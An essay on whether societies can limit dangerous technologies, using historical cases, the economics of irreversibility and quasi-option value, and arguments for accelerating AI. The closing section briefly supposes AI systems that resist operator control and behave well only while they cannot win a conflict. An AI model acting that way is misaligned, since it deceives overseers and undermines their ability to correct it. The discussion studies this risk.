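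Japan is still an example of successful firearms regulation, but under unusual conditions. One government dominated the islands, restricted foreign contact and faced no invader. The restrictions left Japan unable to resist when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports. Its domains then bought and made modern weapons so quickly that armies fought the civil war of 1868 with rifles and artillery.

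### The cane toad

Sugar growers in Queensland wanted a predator for the beetles that were destroying their crop. In 1935 government scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released some 2,400 young toads in August. They had not tested whether the toads would eat the beetles in Australian fields. The toads ate few of the beetles, but they ate many other things and poisoned animals that tried to eat them.

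Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, objected to the release of cane toads in Australia because they might become as great a pest as rabbits. The federal government stopped further releases at the end of 1935, then allowed them again in 1936 under pressure from Queensland. During those few months, the toads lived at a small number of known sites, and a determined hunt might have removed them. A female can lay as many as 30,000 eggs at a time. There are now probably more than 200 million toads, and they have spread across northern Australia into Western Australia.

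Decades of trapping and research, costing many millions of dollars, have not removed cane toads from mainland Australia. Volunteers can clear a pond, but toads from the next one refill it. Scientists have had more success in protecting particular native animals. They have fed northern quolls, which are small spotted marsupials, bits of toad that make them sick, so that they will avoid live toads. They also moved quolls to two toad-free islands in 2003, and the animals thrived there. But within thirteen generations the island quolls had lost their wariness of predators, and dingoes killed many of those that scientists brought back to the mainland.

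### The Conficker worm

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It blocked security updates, which made infected machines hard to fix. Its makers could send new instructions to all the infected machines at once, which might have let them steal data or attack other networks on a huge scale.

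Each machine generated 250 new web addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The makers needed to register only one. Engineers worked out how the addresses were generated and could predict them. In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block them all. The makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains. Each machine tried 500 of these, so if the defenders missed one address a day, the makers could have reached 1% of the machines daily. Within weeks the group persuaded registries around the world to cooperate, and it largely kept that channel closed.

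The worm's makers could still send it commands, because the new version could also pass instructions directly from one infected machine to another. In April 2009 they used this method to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. They never launched the large attack that many people feared, perhaps because the worm had attracted so much attention.

The working group had blocked commands to the infected computers but had not removed the infection. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted about a million infected machines and found no sign that national clean-up campaigns had helped. The infection mostly declined as people replaced old computers. Volunteers did much of the work, and nobody calculated the full cost.

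### Comparing the cases

| Case | Actors who had to cooperate | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Self-replicating? | Strategic advantage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Few large producers, nearly all governments | Good, but some warm the climate | High where monitoring exists | No | Low | Well advanced, complete around 2066 or later |
| Nuclear weapons worldwide | Two governments in 1946, nine now | None that governments trust equally | Tests visible, stored warheads hidden | No | Very high | Partial, with 83% fewer warheads |
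| South Africa's warheads | One government | Ordinary forces and diplomacy | High once inspectors had access | No | Low by 1989 | Nearly complete, uranium kept |
| Recombinant DNA | A small community of laboratories | Weakened microbes | Low for secret work | Yes | Low in science, possibly high in weapons | Nothing lost |
| Firearms in Japan | One dominant government and its domains | Swords and bows | Moderate | No | Low during peace | Partial, reversed after 1853 |
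| Cane toad | Two governments in 1935 | Insecticides, later | High | Yes | None | None on the mainland |
| Conficker | Over 100 registries, millions of owners | Not needed | High, since machines sought contact | Yes | Some, for criminals | Commands mostly blocked, infection slow to fade |

The entries are rough judgements, and seven cases cannot separate the effects of five factors. Comparing some pairs is still informative. South Africa and the United States both had nuclear weapons, but only South Africa had stopped seeing an advantage in them. This suggests that the difficulty of physically dismantling warheads is not the main obstacle to disarmament. The number of actors matters less than one might expect. Nearly every government had to cooperate to save the ozone layer, and they did, whereas the toad spread even though two governments could have prevented it.

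Delay did far more harm to Australia's effort to control cane toads than to the Montreal Protocol, because toads reproduce on their own, while CFCs stop accumulating when factories stop making them. The Conficker computer worm also copied itself, but it depended on outside instructions, and defenders could try to cut those off without finding every infected machine. Biologists at the Asilomar conference arranged a similar advantage in advance by calling for weakened microbes that were unlikely to survive outside the lab.

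Zaidi and Dafoe compare early nuclear technology with AI and find several reasons to expect AI to be harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, its uses are spread across the economy, and inspectors would find it harder to verify what a developer is doing. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack also gains little from more warheads, whereas there is no known level beyond which more capable AI would stop being useful. But they think today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did, and have less sharply opposed interests.

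### Do people never give up powerful technologies?

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and several countries have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared. These cases disprove the blanket claim that nobody has ever given up a powerful technology, which some people use to argue that limits are futile.

A defender of the claim can answer that these governments gave up weapons they did not much need. American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and South Africa's enemies were withdrawing. The claim then becomes that no great power has given up a weapon it considered decisive while a rival still had it. None of the seven cases contradicts this narrower version, and the Baruch Plan supports it. But even if it is true, governments can still limit a technology by acting before it becomes decisive,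 giving it up together, or making it less useful to own. The narrower version also does not apply to CFCs, which were important to industry but gave no country power over another.

### Do societies always adapt in time?

Governments acted within two years of learning about the ozone hole, which seems to support the opposite claim, that people always find a way to cope before the harm becomes too great. But they were also lucky. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he thought the result would have been a catastrophic hole over the whole planet by the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry or had the instruments to track it.

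The cane toad is a counterexample to the claim unless "adapt" covers almost any outcome. Sugar growers eventually controlled the beetles with insecticides, so their industry adapted. But quolls disappeared from much of northern Australia, and people who wanted the old ecosystem back have not got it. Societies have avoided a second nuclear war but have not removed the possibility of one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, but the next officer in that position might judge wrongly.

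### What the historical record leaves out

A loss of control that killed everyone would leave no one to study it. People can therefore only look back on a past in which humanity survived, however dangerous that past was.

Suppose 100 worlds develop a technology that has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and another 100 develop one with a 1% chance. About 50 worlds in the first group survive, and about 99 in the second. Historians in all 149 surviving worlds can truthfully write that no technology has ever destroyed their civilisation. A historian who does not know which technology her world developed should raise her confidence that it was the safer one from 50% to 99/149, or about 66%, because her world survived. Her world's perfect record is therefore some evidence of safety, but not much. Some philosophers would say it is no evidence at all, because she could not have observed anything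 except survival.

Smaller disasters are a better guide because they leave people alive to study them. For example, Australian biologists could count quolls, which are small native predators, before and after cane toads arrived. Near misses also help, such as the 1983 incident in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm, but governments keep many of them secret.

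The record also omits cases of restraint. Sweden worked seriously on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s and gave up in the 1960s. Few people think of this as a country abandoning a technology, because the bomb never existed. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, hundreds of times more powerful than any ever tested, and nobody built it. Not every such case shows restraint, since Teller's bomb would have had little military use. But a list of dangerous technologies that includes only those that exist will make restraint look rarer than it was.

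These omissions do not cancel out, because the missing catastrophes make it look safer to rely on recovery, while the missing inventions make limits look more hopeless. Choosing famous cases also distorts the record, and three successes out of seven would not mean that the next attempt has a 43% chance of success. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the well-documented failure of the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock might have changed. They recommend learning less from the outcome than from how officials used information, formed beliefs and made choices.

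## Is it rational to wait when a step cannot be undone?

A government rarely knows in advance whether a new technology will turn out like gene splicing, which has caused no known disaster, or like the cane toad. Sometimes it could find out by waiting. If it takes an irreversible step today, it gives up the chance to act on what it learns later, and a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out that loss.

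Two economics papers from 1974 showed that it can be rational to wait before taking an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities that might irreversibly damage the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners wait, they can still build the road ten years later, but once they build it, they cannot get the old forest back. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, calculated this way.

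The irreversibility effect is the rule that people who expect to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step than people who do not.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can deploy a technology now or in a few years, and nobody can withdraw it once it is deployed. Deploying now brings benefits worth 10 immediately, followed by another 20 if the technology is safe or a loss of 150 if it is not. The probability that it is safe is 90%.

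| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if unsafe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 13 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 20 | −150 | 3 |

On an ordinary calculation, the government should deploy now, because 13 is better than the zero from never deploying. But if waiting reveals the truth, the government can expect 18. If it waits and learns nothing, it can expect only 3, because it faces the same gamble without the early 10. The difference of 15 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing an irreversible step when waiting brings information that could change the decision.

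In Fisher's version of the theory, the general formula is

quasi-option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where θ is the unknown truth, B(1, θ) is the later benefit with the technology in place, B(0, θ) is the later benefit without it, and E means the average over everything θ might be. In the first term people learn θ and then choose, while in the second they choose on averages alone. The result can't be negative, because somebody who learns the truth is free to ignore it and choose as before.

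Quasi-option value is easy to misuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, not the gain from waiting. In the example, the quasi-option value is 15, but the government gains only 5 by waiting, because waiting is worth 18 and deploying now is worth 13. Traeger's rule is to deploy now only if the ordinary net value, 13, exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of deploying later without having learned anything. Here that sum is 15 + 3, so the government should wait. Leaving out the 3 can reverse the answer. If waiting had only a 75% chance of revealing the truth, the quasi-option value would be 11.25, which is less than 13, but the sum would be 14.25, so waiting would still be better.

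The case for waiting depends on the step being irreversible. If the government could withdraw the technology as soon as it proved unsafe, before it did any harm, deploying at once would be worth 10 + 18 = 28, and waiting would only lose the early benefits. If the government could stop the harm partway, deploying would still be better than waiting as long as the loss stayed below 100. Anyone who expects people to contain most failures is therefore disputing the figure of 150 for the loss.

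Whether to wait also depends on the odds of disaster. A government that is sure to learn the truth by waiting gives up 10 for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing 150. It should wait whenever the chance of disaster is above 10/150, or about 6.7%. If the loss were a hundred times larger, it should wait whenever the chance is above one in 1,500. There is no agreed figure for the loss from human extinction, though some economists have built models that weigh it against faster growth.

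### Does waiting teach anything?

If waiting reveals the truth only with probability q, it is worth 18q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 15q. That exceeds 13 only when q is above 2/3. Two people who agree on every figure in the table can therefore still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who thinks a delay has a 50% chance of settling whether the technology is safe values waiting at 10.5 and would deploy, while someone who puts the chance at 90% values it at 16.5 and would wait.

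The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that people gain nothing by delaying if they cannot learn more while they wait. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay could also help if the step itself becomes more beneficial. For example, engineers might build better safeguards in the meantime. The value of a moratorium therefore depends largely on what people do while it lasts.

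Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. That assumption suits a forest, because botanists can study it without cutting it down. But people learn about many technologies mainly by using them, so a government that only waits may learn very little.

A small trial may be the best choice in that case. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals the truth, and has a tenth of the early benefit and a tenth of the harm. It is worth 1 + 18 − 1.5 = 17.5, nearly as much as learning the truth without deploying anything. But this works only if a small trial can do only a little harm. With cane toads, a small release was enough to start an invasion. If a trial could cause the whole loss of 150, it would be worth 1 + 18 − 15 = 4, much less than deploying in full. The government would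 then need to learn while keeping the technology contained, such as through experiments in a sealed laboratory.

### Does delay have irreversible costs of its own?

The government may never recover the 10 it gives up by waiting. If the technology is a medicine, the 10 includes the lives of patients who die before regulators approve it. Delay can also cause other losses, for instance if a skilled team breaks up and its members find other work. If these losses total 2, waiting is worth only 1 + 15q and is the better choice only if q exceeds 0.8.

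The example also has only one decision-maker. Suppose a rival country might deploy the technology during the delay, leaving the country that waited with none of the benefits but the same disaster if the technology proved unsafe. If the rival does deploy first, the waiting country's expected result is −15. Even if waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, it beats deploying only if the chance that the rival deploys first is below about 15%. An agreement that kept both countries from deploying would restore the case for waiting, if each trusted the other to keep it.

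Precautions can be irreversible as well. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applies this to climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that has installed equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to matter less than people feared, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between these two effects. Pindyck also summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's, in which people who expect to learn faster should pollute less today if precautions have no sunk (unrecoverable) costs. If precautions do have sunk costs, faster learning could be a reason to pollute either less or more.

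Pindyck's own model shows how strong the argument for delaying a precaution can be. In it, a government can pay a one-time sunk cost to end emissions whose harm per tonne varies unpredictably. With a discount rate of 4%, no overall trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year, his formula implies that the government should wait until the harm is twice as great as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would require. However, the harm in this version of the model grows in proportion to the pollution and never becomes catastrophic, so the doubling does not apply to a step that might end in catastrophe. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but concluded that governments should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough.

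Governments waste less on an unnecessary precaution if they can lift it cheaply. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. By the same reasoning, a moratorium with an end date is easier to justify under uncertainty than a permanent ban. But even a short halt could cause large losses that could not be recovered if it let a rival take a lasting lead.

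### When expecting to learn does not favour caution

The irreversibility effect does not hold for every kind of choice. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that the prospect of learning more always counts against an irreversible step if the choice is all or nothing. Information is useful only to someone who can still act on it, so better information raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of committing unchanged. He also found that the more a planner expects to learn, the less farmland the planner should pave over for highways now.

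But the effect can fail when people choose an amount and today's choice also changes what they will have to work with later. Epstein gives the example of a saver who spreads her wealth over three periods. Before the second period, she will learn something about what her investments will earn in the third. She can't unspend money, which gives her a reason to save more now and use the information when it comes. But she also knows she will invest more wisely later, so she can worry less about the future and spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike risk. She saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

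Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked a similar question about a product that may prove harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. For preferences like those of Epstein's saver, this condition again requires a relative risk aversion below 1. Many economic models use higher values, which would make the prospect of better science a reason to do less about the product today.

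Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect is more robust than these results suggest. They show that some conditions other economists thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so it can hold without them. They accept two exceptions but consider them special cases that are probably unimportant in practice.

In technology policy, the exceptions apply to questions of degree, such as how fast to enlarge AI systems from year to year, but not to a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights.

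Economists have rarely estimated the size of quasi-option value in real decisions. One study described by the OECD found that it justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they wanted for committing at once, without another year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

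### The precautionary principle

Every calculation so far needed a probability, and there may be no reliable one for a new technology. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions like this one sensible. Under these versions, incomplete evidence is no excuse for doing nothing, but governments must still work out which measures are worth their cost.

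Strong versions of the precautionary principle, which has at least twenty definitions, go much further. One example would forbid a technology until its developer proves it safe. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein objects that the principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because precautions carry risks too. A government that closes nuclear power stations to prevent a meltdown may end up burning more coal, and the smoke kills people. A rule against whatever might do serious harm would forbid both keeping the stations open and closing them. Sunstein thinks such a rule gives guidance only to people who overlook many of the risks.

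His objection defeats a rule that treats all serious harms alike, but it has less force against a rule about irreversible harms, because sometimes only one of the available choices carries such a harm. Sunstein himself proposes two narrower principles of this kind in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In the worked example, a government certain to learn the truth by waiting should pay at most 5 for that option.

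In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends a principle of that name, which calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. One of his reasons is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm, even when it is unlikely. Another is that politicians put off precautions that would cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. He adds that regulators sometimes face uncertainty, meaning that they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

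Both principles require a way to tell which harms are special. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. One test is whether a loss reduces people's flexibility to deal with an uncertain future, and another is whether it destroys something unique. The two tests can lead to different decisions. When nobody expects to learn anything, quasi-option value is zero, but a person who thinks an old forest is irreplaceable may still refuse to cut it down.

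A government may also have good reason to refuse a step even if it expects to learn nothing and places no special value on what it might lose. If the chance of disaster in the worked example were 20%, deploying now would be worth 10 + 16 − 30 = −4, which is worse than never deploying. Some defenders of limits make the related argument that the worst mistakes would allow no second attempt.

Other versions of the principle concern procedure. One, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, reverses the burden of proof, so that developers have to show that a technology is safe. Regulators then have to decide how much proof to demand. Suppose the government in the worked example waits for a safety test and deploys only what passes. If the test catches every dangerous technology, waiting is worthwhile only if the test fails fewer than about 28% of the safe ones.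 If it passes every safe technology, waiting is worthwhile only if it misses fewer than a third of the dangerous ones. Demanding absolute proof, which no technology could provide, would leave the government with 0, compared with 13 from deploying untested.

### Which possibilities deserve a response?

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts of each precautionary rule: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. Much of the disagreement about the principle comes from people filling in these parts differently.

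Manson mainly criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, which bans an activity if there is even a bare possibility that it leads to catastrophe. A student essay on his argument, *Final paper for PHIL321*, reports that he considered this version self-defeating but did not reject the general form. The ban itself might also lead to catastrophe. For instance, a ban on advanced AI might set off a nuclear war if one great power tried to enforce it against another, so the catastrophe principle would forbid the ban as well.

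A defender of the precautionary principle can require more than a bare possibility of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version that applies only where there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to the catastrophe. This excludes many far-fetched scenarios, but a war over an enforced ban also has a plausible mechanism, so people would still have to judge which danger is more likely.

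In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an article about nanotechnology, Hansson calls such reasoning "mere possibility arguments", which people can use both for and against a new technology. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), he proposes a procedure for deciding which of these arguments to take seriously.

If the worry were that an engineered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread around the world, Hansson would first look for opposing possibilities, perhaps that the microbe could clean up a pollutant that nothing else removes. Scientists would then examine each possibility and might refute some, for example by showing that the microbe dies outside the laboratory. Next he would apply two symmetry tests to see whether there are equally good arguments on the opposite side. He would treat a surviving possibility as more serious if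 its effects would be new, could spread without limit in space or time, or would interfere with a complex system such as an ecosystem. Finally, he would have decision-makers imagine looking back on their choice and seek an option they could still defend.

This procedure gives reasons to worry more about a microbe that can multiply than about a new kind of car, even if somebody can imagine a disaster involving either. It does not produce a number, and two careful people could follow it and disagree. In the worked example, a government that deployed at once and lost 150 would have to defend taking a 10% risk of disaster for an extra 10. A government that waited and found the technology safe would have to defend losing that 10, which would be much harder if the loss were patients' lives rather than money.

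## Why do some people want to accelerate whatever the long-term risk?

Some supporters of acceleration base their whole case on the irreversible losses that delay causes, such as the deaths of patients when a cure arrives a year late. Others want speed because they think that nobody can steer technology, that a rival would otherwise win, or that people become safer by making mistakes. Still others would be content for machines to take over. These groups disagree considerably, and an objection that refutes one group's argument may not apply to the others.

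### Delay costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that slowing it down delays this. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls letting people die whom AI could have saved a form of murder. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, which would mean that everybody else bears nearly all the loss from a delay.

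Andreessen gives little weight to deaths that AI might cause. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including the ones technology created. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his manifesto's list of enemy ideas, which includes existential risk and the precautionary principle. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on their firm's podcast, and the firm reposted the episode in January 2026.

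Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end. About 62 million people die each year. If faster AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more of the people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 6.2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or roughly one in 1,300. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about one in 130. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

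*I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) reports that a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. If he is right, a year's delay that led to 6.2 million deaths would still save lives overall if it removed a hundredth of the danger. But for someone who puts the chance at one in a million, removing the danger completely would save only 8,200 lives on average, so the delay would lose far more lives than it saved.

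Andreessen's supporters can reply that deaths from disease are certain while extinction is a guess, and that a year's delay might not reduce the danger. Fortune doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, which suggests exempting medical tools from any limit. That exemption would help less if the same general-purpose models did both medical research and dangerous things. These arguments show that a delay needs a fairly small but real reduction in risk to justify it, not that *any* deceleration is wrong. Accelerationists who make them mostly don't believe the reduction is real.

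### Nobody can steer technology

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the entire economy, doubt that people have much choice in the matter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has three premises:

1. People invent a technology soon after they have what it requires.
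2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
3. AI that replaces workers completely will offer such advantages, because it removes the limit that human labour puts on output.

They conclude that AI will eventually do virtually all jobs, and that a developer can only hasten this or leave it to somebody else.

They support the first premise with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. If von Ohain had abandoned his engine on principle, the first working jet engine would have come about a month later.

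Barnett and colleagues support their second premise with examples of failed prohibitions. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. American nuclear power did decline, but they say this was because coal and gas were adequate substitutes. They accept that nobody has cloned a human being, but they think cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so it has not yet tested people's restraint.

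The entrepreneur Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If people forgo a technology, the theory's defenders can always say that the technology wasn't decisive enough. He gives cases where people did not follow the supposedly fixed path. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use carts, even ones pushed by hand. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the subsidies helped make it cheap. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, although it might improve.

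The jet engine example supports a narrower conclusion than Barnett and colleagues draw. It suggests that one inventor's restraint changes little, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone able to build the technology agreed to stop. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. That is a large concession, because delay can be worthwhile even when the outcome is inevitable, as when doctors try to postpone a patient's death.

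Drago asks why a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable, as Mechanize does at the end of the essay. Its founders could answer that they are hiring to make automation come sooner. That is consistent with inevitability, but it means people control the timing, so the founders need a separate reason to want automation early. They argue that it would bring abundance and cures that would lengthen billions of lives, which is also Andreessen's argument.

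In September 2026, George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, made the more modest claim that "the genie's out of the bottle", because models capable of dangerous behaviour are already in circulation, some with open weights (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He is right that slowing new development would not recall those models, but it could still affect whether anyone releases more dangerous ones.

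### A rival would win

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. When reporters asked President Donald Trump about this the next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He allowed that guardrails were possible. But he also said that the people raising the subject were warning of things that would not happen, according to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026).

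On 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He said opponents of AI were helping people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*). In posts quoted by Mint, Trump likened the warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax.

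Huang's position was milder. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science", but praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, who had warned publicly that Anthropic was moving too fast. Huang advised any AI company that felt it had lost control to slow down or pause. Raj reports that Huang thought this should be voluntary, with no need for government involvement. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) adds that he thought the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train advanced AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

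People can accept that the danger is real and still argue for acceleration because of rivalry between countries. They argue that the leader in AI will gain decisive economic and military power, that a rival will carry on if their own country stops, and that falling behind is worse than sharing the risk. They conclude that their country should keep going even if it would prefer everyone to stop.

Asianet Newsable quotes the investment manager Gene Munster explaining this with the prisoner's dilemma. He told investors not to expect a real slowdown and compared the likely change to a car slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet if both compete, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The left half of this table shows such a game between two countries, A and B, with invented payoffs. The right half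 adds a risk from racing, a disaster that would lower each country's payoff by 100. The chance of disaster is 2% if one country races and 2.5% if both do.

| A's choice | No shared danger, B paces | No shared danger, B races | Shared danger, B paces | Shared danger, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Without the shared danger, A should race even if it is certain that B will pace, because racing gets it 4 and pacing gets it 3. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the danger, A still does better to race if B races, but it does better to pace if B paces, which game theorists call a stag hunt. On these figures, A should pace whenever it thinks the chance that B will pace is above one in three. Inspections that reassured each country about the other could then be enough to stop the race, whereas in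 a prisoner's dilemma the countries would also need penalties for cheating.

People who accept the risk can therefore answer Munster that he may have named the wrong game. Coxon makes a similar point without the mathematics in Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, which relays a Reuters report. He warns that without coordination the two countries could end up with AI that is equally dangerous whoever wins. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, says that developers facing intense competition are tempted to cut corners on safety.

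Supporters of the race can reply that, even in a stag hunt, whoever slows down alone gets the worst result in the table. Amodei himself called the rivalry with China the hardest dilemma for any limit on speed, because each side would need very strict ways to check on the other, and these could take years to build. Trump replied that winning would itself help to address the risks. This has some merit, because a country two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety. But its companies would have to agree to use the lead that way, and a government that considers the danger a hoax has little reason to ask them.

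### People learn safety from mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which officials try to predict dangers and prevent them, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that nobody can foresee most of the harm a new technology will do, and that people become safer mainly through the wealth and knowledge they gain by trying things. A new vaccine may injure a few people and protect millions, and a rule that allowed no trial without a guarantee against error would keep it off the market. Wildavsky concluded that societies should usually take many small risks and correct their mistakes quickly. He accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know how to prevent it.

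Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has applied similar reasoning to digital technology. On the blog Technology Liberation Front, he complains that scholars who want to control technologies early rarely explain how, and predicts that societies will adapt and "muddle through" as they have before. He thinks the Collingridge dilemma contains an implicit case for pre-emptive control, though Collingridge's own remedy, making decisions that can be corrected, is closer to Wildavsky's approach than to the precautionary principle. Like the founders of Mechanize, Thierer opposes heavy restrictions, but they think the main course of technology is fixed, while he thinks societies can shape it as it develops.

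The Mechanize founders do think people can make individual products safer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that cars and aeroplanes became safe because engineers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong. They say the same of OpenAI's language models, which became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released them and patched the problems users ran into. The essay is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, and they note that Microsoft is already in a similar position, too powerful to switch off like a tool but nowhere near powerful enough to conquer the world.

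In a 1980 discussion of nuclear power, the political philosopher Robert Goodin objected that learning from errors is sensible only if people have reason to expect the errors to be small, notice each one, and have time to act on it. A long intermediate period in AI development would meet these conditions only if the mistakes of weaker systems resembled those of stronger ones. An AI system that cannot win a conflict with its operators has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, so its good record may be little evidence of what a stronger system would do.

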